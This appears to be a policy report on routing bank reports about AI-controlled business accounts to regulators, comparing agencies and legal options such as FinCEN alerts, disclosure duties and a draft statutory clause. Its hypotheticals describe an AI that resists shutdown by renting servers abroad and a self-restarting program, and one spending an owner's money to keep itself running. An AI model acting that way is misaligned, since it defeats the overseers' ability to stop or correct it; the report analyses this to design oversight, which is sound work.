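| FIU alone | Can receive them, but struggles to pass them on | Little | Refers suspected crimes; some FIUs can freeze accounts | Strict rules, uneven record-keeping | Many, but for financial crime |
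| AI institute | Needs a new legal basis | Strong | Little | Untested with bank data | Other AI institutes |
| Security or cyber agency | Restricted at home | Some | Strong against hostile actors | Very strong | Intelligence partners |
| Financial supervisor | Yes, where it concerns a bank's conduct | Little | Strong over banks | Strong | Other supervisors |
| Tax authority | Yes, where it concerns tax | Little | Strong over unpaid tax | Strong | Other tax authorities |
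| FIU collects, AI institute analyses | Possible if the law allows the transfer | Strong | Little without new powers | Depends on the transfer | Both sets |

The reports could go to the FIU alone, which already has the reporting channels and foreign contacts that would take longest to build. About 335,000 firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN, the US FIU, and the Egmont Group connects it to FIUs in most of the world. In 2025 FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign FIUs and answered 1,115. But Egmont's principles for exchanging information concern money laundering and terrorist financing, so a foreign FIU might not answer a question about a lawful company.

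The main problem with sending reports only to the FIU is that its staff would look for crime, find none and close the file. An FIU could also come under political pressure if the accounts belonged to an influential AI company. Freigang and colleagues found gaps in the rules for appointing or dismissing the FIU's head in 12 of the 20 countries. In the United States, the Treasury Secretary appoints FinCEN's director without Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

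**An AI institute.** Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before and after launch, and researches how people can keep control of them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and its refined mission is to build a scientific evidence base for policymakers, according to the industry body techUK (2025). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Staff at such an institute are the most likely to recognise an AI that is preparing to escape human control.

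These institutes, though, usually judge a model by how it behaves in tests. A bank report contains a company's name and two monthly totals, which reveal almost nothing about the model. Because governments set them up to do research and work with AI developers, the institutes also lack an FIU's long experience with confidential bank records and its legal powers to obtain them.

The reports could go to a security or cyber agency. A security service can investigate a threat before anyone commits a crime, keep the investigation secret and ask allied services for help. It would be the natural recipient if a foreign state secretly ran the AI. The Treasury has an intelligence office, whose head represents the department in the intelligence community under the U.S. Code.

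But most of these accounts would belong to law-abiding people at home, where democracies limit what intelligence agencies may do. American law, for example, bars the CIA from internal security work, and Canada's FIU may inform the security service only about defined threats. Secrecy would also make it hard for the public to learn whether the agency was misusing the reports.

The reports could go to a financial supervisor or tax authority, since both already deal with lawful activity. A bank supervisor can order a bank to correct its records without accusing the customer of anything, and a tax authority expects every company to report its income. For account C, the tax authority might be the first to notice a problem, because no living officer can sign the company's return. It could then calculate the tax itself and collect it from the account.

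Once the company had paid its tax, though, the tax authority would have no more reason to look at the AI, and US law tightly limits how it may share tax information with other agencies. A bank supervisor would also have no reason to look further once the bank had followed the rules. FinCEN may become more like a supervisor itself, since its April 2026 proposal in the Federal Register would give it a larger role in overseeing banks' compliance programmes. That role would help FinCEN check whether banks were filing reports about AIs, but it wouldn't help FinCEN understand those reports.

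An FIU could collect the reports and an AI institute could analyse them. Banks would keep their existing reporting channel, and the institute would add the expertise that FIUs lack. Parts of this arrangement already exist. The Dutch and Canadian FIUs pass some information to their security services, and FinCEN's data reaches hundreds of agencies with different missions.

*Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), by the Treasury's inspector general, describes how an American agency gets access to data collected under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The agency sends FinCEN a written request, FinCEN decides whether the need fits the purposes of the BSA, and the two sign an agreement. By 2019, eleven agencies had received complete copies of the data, and about 35,000 of their users could search them.

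The same audit found that FinCEN had not documented why it began giving out complete copies or checked whether agencies still needed them. One bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, held the data for more than a decade without a signed agreement, until FinCEN ended its access in 2022, according to FedScoop's *Treasury watchdog finds poor data practices in financial crimes unit*. FinCEN has since said it will reassess each agency's access every five years. An AI institute should therefore receive only the reports on AI-run accounts, preferably with codes in place of names, as in the version that might satisfy EU courts.

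A cheaper option is to lend the FIU two or three AI specialists, so that the data stays within the FIU. Freigang and colleagues found that secondments, liaison officers and joint task forces make financial intelligence more likely to lead to an investigation. Britain has the beginnings of a link between its AI specialists and its FIU. In 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the AI Security Institute would work with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and a defence laboratory, according to SC UK. The Home Office oversees the National Crime Agency, which houses the British FIU. Kyle was not talking about bank reports, but officials could use the same link to share them.

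Of these options, combining an FIU with an AI institute looks best for a government that wants to find dangerous AI systems rather than just count accounts. It would still need new law, and its advantage over an FIU alone depends on how widely reports can be shared.

### One report on account C

Suppose Congress has required the monthly report described earlier. Company C's AI truthfully tells the bank that its manager is dead. The bank then reports that $40,000 came in, $5,000 went out, nobody approves the payments, and no living person can stop the software.

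Under the first model, FinCEN handles the report alone. It arrives with about 88,000 others that day. FinCEN's software flags it because it contains the word "none", and an analyst reads it. She finds real customers, paid invoices and no link to any known suspect.

The analyst has two modest reasons to pass the report on. She can tell the bank's supervisor that the company has no valid control person, and the tax authority that the company may not have filed a return. The supervisor makes sure that the bank updates its file or closes the account, and the tax authority collects what the company owes. Both agencies have then done their jobs, but the AI may still be running and looking for another bank. The report goes no further because nobody who handled it was responsible for finding out what the AI was or what it meant to do with the money.

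Under the second model, FinCEN collects the report and an AI institute analyses it. The first obstacle is that measuring an AI's lawful wealth is not a purpose of the BSA, so FinCEN would probably have to refuse the institute access unless Congress added that purpose.

Suppose Congress has done so. The institute's analyst still doesn't know which model runs company C or where that model runs, because the report leaves out suppliers to protect privacy. She asks FinCEN to find out whom the company pays. FinCEN's standard way to question banks about a customer, section 314(a), requires reasonable suspicion of terrorism or money laundering. The bank could answer voluntarily, but the safe harbor probably wouldn't cover it. A cautious bank would ask for a court order, and the institute has no crime to cite when applying for one.

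If the bank does answer, the institute learns that company C pays a cloud provider $5,000 a month. It then asks the provider what is running on its servers for company C. If the provider says it is a widely sold coding model doing ordinary work, the institute can close the case with much better reason than FinCEN had under the first reporting model.

But suppose the AI has also rented spare servers in three countries and written a program that restarts it there if anyone shuts it down. Neither a bank nor an FIU would have noticed that. The institute can warn the provider, which may be able to cancel the contract under its terms, but the copies abroad would keep running. The institute can also ask the state's attorney general to seek a court order dissolving the company, which many states allow if a company obtained its registration by fraud or keeps abusing its legal powers. Company C registered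 truthfully and sells working code, so a judge might well refuse.

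## What change in law would create a mandate?

No bank has to report account B, and if a bank did, FinCEN would have no clear authority to pass the report to an AI institute. Possible remedies range from a notice FinCEN could publish within weeks to an international standard that could take most of a decade.

### An advisory with a keyword

FinCEN regularly publishes alerts, like its 2024 one on deepfakes, that describe a suspicious pattern and give banks a keyword to put in their SARs. It can do this without a new law and without asking for public comment.

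A recent example is FinCEN's "Alert on Risks Associated with Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions" (title as given in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures*, 2026). The agents are foreign intermediaries who tell American money transmitters to pay somebody else, not AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026), FinCEN asked firms to write "FIN2026FOREIGNAGENT" in their reports and acknowledged that the filings behind its $8 billion figure can include lawful activity.

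An alert about AI could work the same way. It might list warning signs such as a control person who cannot describe any recent decision. Regulators have already treated a lawful trait as a warning sign, but the trait had to point towards a crime. BDO reports that in June 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators named the use of an ITIN, a tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number, as a risk indicator for payroll tax fraud.

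An AI keyword would therefore label reports that banks already file and add few new ones. Accounts A and B would stay unreported. If the bank's questions about account C went unanswered, its report on that account would include the keyword. The alert would be hard to challenge in court because it would not be binding. Some banks might close AI-run accounts without reporting them.

### An amended SAR rule

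FinCEN could also propose a change to the SAR rule and take comments. It might restore the "class of customer" wording it dropped in 1996, or add a trigger for accounts where the bank cannot identify a living person who can stop the software.

The restored wording would cover the altered version of account B, but only until the owner explained the AI. The new trigger would cover account C, where the missing control person is arguably a breach of the ownership rules. Neither would cover account B as first described, because the statute still requires a possible violation of law.

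The U.S. Code creates another obstacle. Before the Treasury requires suspicious-transaction reports, it must consult the Attorney General and bank supervisors, and weigh the burden on firms against the benefits to law enforcement and intelligence agencies "in countering financial crime". Reports on lawful earnings would offer no such benefit unless some of the accounts turned out to be criminal, and a bank that sued would make that argument.

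### A duty to disclose AI control

Congress could create a new duty whose breach would be reportable, without amending the reporting statute. American law already imposes a duty of this kind on people carrying cash across the border. A traveller may take any amount out of the country but must report more than $10,000, and the government can seize undeclared money.

Applied to AI, the duty would work in four steps:

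1. Congress requires a company to tell its bank when software can make payments from its account without human approval.
2. The bank asks the question when the account opens and once a year afterwards, and keeps the answer.
3. The bank's monitoring suggests that software controls an account whose owner has not disclosed it.
4. The company may now have broken a law, so the bank has a "possible violation" to report. The safe harbor protects the report even in Florida, where courts require a good-faith suspicion.

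Whether the bank *must* report depends on which kind of law Congress puts the duty in. If it is an ordinary consumer-protection rule, the bank may report a breach but probably doesn't have to, because the missing form did not produce the income and so none of the three triggers fits. If Congress makes wilful concealment a federal crime, the banking regulators' rules would require banks to report it. The threshold would be $5,000 when the bank can identify a suspect. Payment firms outside those rules would not have to report it.

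The BSA is the best place for a disclosure requirement. An owner who hid the AI to avoid disclosing it would arguably meet the SAR rule's existing evasion trigger, but one who merely forgot to disclose it would not. FinCEN could cover both cases by adding a sentence to the rule that makes a missing or false disclosure reportable. Each report would concern a possible violation, as the statute requires.

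FinCEN can probably require banks to ask about AI earnings without new legislation from Congress. Its power over the companies themselves is more doubtful. Section 5318(a)(2) mentions "nonfinancial trades or businesses", but the BSA uses that phrase for businesses that report large cash payments. A software company paid by bank transfer doesn't receive such payments.

The owner of account A approves the spending, so she has nothing to disclose. The owner of account B must tell her bank. If she does, she has complied and the bank files no SAR. If she doesn't and the bank finds out, it files one. In account C, the duty to update the answer arises after the manager has died, so no living person can meet it. The law could let the AI file the update for the company, and a truthful AI would then keep the company in compliance.

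SARs would identify only the owners who hid the AI or forgot to mention it. Other owners' disclosures would stay in the banks' files, where the government wouldn't see them, and these could include the large accounts that worry people most. The duty therefore needs a second part that requires banks to send the disclosures to an agency.

A challenger to a disclosure statute would rely on the privacy arguments that companies raised against the Corporate Transparency Act. The Eleventh Circuit upheld that Act in December 2025, but the Treasury had already exempted nearly every company the Act covered. A disclosure statute would need to specify which exemptions the Treasury may not grant.

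### Could an existing or proposed law supply the duty?

Of several bills on AI agents introduced in Congress in 2026, Senator Mark Warner's comes closest to creating a mandate. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). His office's June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require anyone who offers or operates an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent uses special interfaces on large platforms. These are services with more than 50 million American customers, including personal finance services, so the largest banking and payment apps might qualify. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the resulting list as a way for people to establish human ownership of an agent.

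A breach of the draft's requirements would count as a violation of an FTC rule, so a bank could report it voluntarily with legal protection. But the draft covers only an agent "expressly authorized by a user", with documented, limited and revocable authority. Account C has no user, so it falls outside the draft. In account B, the register would probably list the company that supplied the agent but omit the owner's account. The duty to keep records of the agent's actions benefits only the user. An agent that logs in with the owner's password wouldn't use the special interface, so it might not need to register at all.

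One clause in the Warner draft could still matter, because it bars an agent from managing a user's financial accounts in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment. If the AI in account B spent the owner's money on spare servers to keep itself running, it would arguably breach that duty, and a bank that noticed could report it. An AI that only let the balance grow would not breach it.

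Other proposals fit less well:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced on 3 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance for organisations on finding agents in their systems and verifying who built and operates them. One sponsor said that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). But guidance creates no duty to break. It could help a bank work out which of its customers are using agents.
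- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). It has nothing to do with who controls money.
- The EU's AI Act has transparency duties, in Article 50, that took effect in August 2026. They require AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, so a bank clerk might learn that a caller is a machine without learning who controls the account. Nair (2026) reported no enforcement action over agents' behaviour in the first five weeks.
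- State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, by the count in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), but chatbot bills mostly concern conversations.

Senator Mark Warner also wrote to the Treasury in June to ask for rules on AI agents in finance. His seven questions, which his office published in *Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand and Develop Rules Around Agentic AI* (2026), cover bank vendors, new payment systems, liability for mistakes and security, but not suspicious-activity reports.

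So no existing or proposed law would require the owner of account B to tell anyone that an AI runs it. The closest existing duty is the control test for company accounts, which already requires a company to name a responsible human. The only thing missing is a question about what that human does.

### A new trigger in the reporting statute

Congress could amend section 5318(g)(1) to let the Treasury require reports on suspicious transactions "or transactions from an account that no human controls". Reporting would no longer depend on a possible violation, so accounts B and C would both become reportable. The requirement could then be challenged only on constitutional grounds.

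The amendment would extend the rest of the subsection to the new reports. The safe harbor would apply at once, because it covers any disclosure made under the subsection. The ban on telling customers about a report would need rewording, because it fits poorly when the owner herself told the bank about the AI. The subsection also directs the receiving agency to refer reports to law enforcement, bank supervisors or intelligence agencies protecting against international terrorism. An AI institute is none of these, so Congress would have to add one to the list.

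The word "may" is a bigger weakness, because an AI amendment that left the decision to the Treasury could go unimplemented, as has happened with antiquities dealers. In January 2021, Congress added them to the businesses the BSA covers, but the change takes effect only when FinCEN writes the rules. According to BDO, FinCEN asked for comments that September, missed Congress's December deadline for a proposal and withdrew the project in April 2025. Antiquities dealers still have no duties under the 2021 change.

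### A separate report

A stand-alone report, such as the monthly one sketched earlier, would go in its own section of the BSA. Nobody would have to call the customer suspicious, and Congress could write the report's purposes, recipients and deletion dates from scratch. Account B would appear in the report as soon as it passed the threshold, and account C once the bank's information was up to date.

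Congress would also have more freedom than FinCEN to set the threshold. Courts rejected FinCEN's $200 figure at the border because agencies must justify their choices, and that requirement doesn't apply to a number in a statute.

### International standards

FATF could amend its standards to cover accounts controlled by software, and its members would then have to change their own laws. That can take eight years and leave most countries without enforcement, as happened with crypto. FATF's members would also have to agree that its work should cover lawful earnings.

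In the EU, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the 2024 regulation, and the Parliament and the member states would have to pass it. The Commission proposed that regulation in July 2021, and it will apply from July 2027. A short amendment could pass faster, but it would have to be necessary and proportionate under the Charter.

| Option | Who adopts it | Account A | Account B | Account C | Main legal weakness |
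|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory with a keyword | FinCEN | No report | No report | Only if the bank has another reason to report | Few, unless examiners treat it as binding |
| Amended SAR rule | FinCEN, after comments | No report | No report once the owner explains | Report | May exceed the statute |
| Duty to disclose | Congress | Nothing to disclose | Disclosure, or a SAR if she hides the AI | Disclosure by the AI, or a SAR | Privacy claims, exemptions |
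| New trigger in the statute | Congress, then FinCEN | No report | Report | Report | Fourth Amendment |
| Separate report | Congress | No report | Report above the threshold | Report if the bank's file is current | Fourth Amendment |
| FATF standard and EU amendment | FATF members, EU lawmakers | Probably none | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | EU Charter |

### A draft clause

The most workable version combines the duty to disclose with a short report from the bank. Its elements could be:

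1. **Control.** Software controls an account if it can choose who receives a payment, or how much, and the payment can go out before a human has seen and approved both. Standing orders and payroll formulas that a human set in advance don't count.
2. **Trigger.** The duty applies to a business account once software controls it and more than $10,000 a month goes in or out.
3. **Filer.** The company tells its bank within 30 days and confirms the answer each year. If it has no living manager, the software may file for it and must write "none" where the form asks who can stop it. Every three months, the bank sends the answer and the monthly totals to FinCEN.
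4. **Missing or false answers.** These are violations of the BSA, and a bank that suspects one must file a SAR. Only wilful lies are crimes.
5. **Safe harbor.** The bank is not liable for a report under the clause, whether or not it suspects an offence, and it may tell the customer about the report. Disclosure alone is not a ground for suspicion.
6. **Recipient.** FinCEN receives the reports and shares them with a named AI institute, with a code in place of each company's name. The institute gets the name only after an independent official approves a written reason. Measuring money under software control becomes a stated purpose of the BSA.
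7. **Exemptions.** The Treasury may exempt regulated financial firms and listed companies, but not American companies as a class.
8. **Expiry.** The clause lapses five years after the first reports unless Congress renews it. Congress's auditors report after three years on what anyone used the data for, and FinCEN deletes the names when the clause lapses.

Suppose the owner of account B stops approving payments on 1 March. She has until the end of the month to tell her bank. The bank's next report shows $40,000 coming in and $5,000 going out each month, and lists the owner as the person who can stop the software. If she had instead told the bank that she approved every payment, and the account had made 900 payments that month at all hours, the bank would have reason to suspect a false answer and would have to file a SAR.

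The definition of control will cause the most trouble, because an owner who approves payments without reading them still counts as in control. A stricter test, such as whether she understood each payment, would be more accurate, but no bank could apply it.

### The case against any mandate

No one has shown that lawful earning by AIs causes harm. AI-run businesses mostly lose money, and there is no documented case of an AI lawfully building up wealth that its owner could not reclaim. The Hugging Face attack, which Davis Wright Tremaine says involved about 700 agents, shows that agents can act together without permission, but not how they would use money. Supporters of a mandate can answer that nobody is measuring AI-controlled money, so the absence of documented cases is weak evidence that there are none. But that is a better reason for a survey than for a permanent reporting duty, and a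 six-month order to a handful of firms could produce that survey.

**FinCEN might not be able to read all the reports.** Most cash reports went unread. Reporting every three months would cut the earlier estimate from 864,000 filings a year to 288,000, about 1% of what FinCEN receives. If AI agents spread to ten times as many businesses, there would be 2.9 million a year. Software can sort filings this simple, but FinCEN would still need people to follow up the worrying ones, and its budget request includes no staff for this.

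**Avoidance is easy.** An owner can split a business among several companies, click "approve" without looking, or bank abroad. The clause makes some of this riskier, because a false answer to the bank becomes reportable. But however it is drafted, it would not cover an AI that keeps crypto in its own wallet and never deals with a bank, so the reports would describe the best-behaved AIs in the most detail.

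**Lawful businesses would be under surveillance.** The owner of account B has done nothing wrong, and the government would collect her company's figures in case software like hers became dangerous. Codes, narrow fields and an expiry date would reduce the intrusion but not remove it. Opponents can also point out that Congress has repeatedly widened the BSA since 1970 and let little of it lapse. Supporters can reply that companies already file tax returns showing more than this, though the tax authority collects those to assess tax the company owes.

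The objections about harm and avoidance are the strongest. They apply most to a new statutory trigger or a permanent report, which would impose costs now for a problem that may arrive later, and least to asking one more question when a company opens an account.

### The direction of US policy

FinCEN's main reform moves away from requiring new reports. Its April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programs, which replaced a 2024 version, would direct banks' effort towards higher-risk customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), banking regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before any significant supervisory action, and would not second-guess a bank's reasonable choices about resources. A bank that judged well-documented AI-run companies to be low risk could therefore spend less time on them, which would make account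 B harder to find.

Comments closed on 9 June. BDO expects banks to have about 12 months to comply once FinCEN issues a final rule. The Federal Reserve published its own version in July, without the 30-day notice.

The proposal would also make banks take account of FinCEN's national priorities, which include corruption, fraud and weapons proliferation. The list dates from June 2021 and does not mention AI agents. The law requires an update at least every four years, and BDO noted in August that the update was overdue. Adding AI-run accounts would be a small change, and the Treasury would then have to consider them when it imposes suspicious-transaction reports. But the list has to match the government's strategy against illicit finance, so FinCEN would have to present AI control as a risk of crime.

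Banks also have a new reason not to close such accounts. A presidential order of August 2025 targets banks that restrict customers on grounds that include their "lawful business activity", and Gibson Dunn describes reports that prosecutors subpoenaed several large banks about it in June 2026. No regulator has said whether letting an AI run a company counts, but the wording seems to cover it. Keeping these accounts open at supervised banks would help a reporting rule, because the banks could then report on them.

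The best opening is a proposal that FinCEN issued on 17 November 2026 to change the rules on identifying the owners of company accounts. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) lists three changes:

- it would make the February relief from repeated ownership checks permanent;
- it would state explicitly that banks may collect extra information about owners to reduce risk;
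- it would specify what banks must collect about each owner.

The permission to collect more information would let a cautious bank ask whether the named control person approves payments, but a compulsory question would go in the list of required information. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, probably until sometime in January 2027. Anyone who wants banks to record AI control could ask FinCEN now to add the question, although FinCEN might have to publish a second proposal first, because a final rule cannot differ too much from the proposed one.

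A duty to disclose would probably have a better chance of passing in a bill on AI agents than in one on bank reporting, whose sponsors want fewer filings. The Warner draft would require the FTC to write its rules together with two banking regulators. To cover account C, Congress would have to extend the draft to agents that no user has authorised. To cover account B, it would have to require that FinCEN receive the names of the accounts those agents control.
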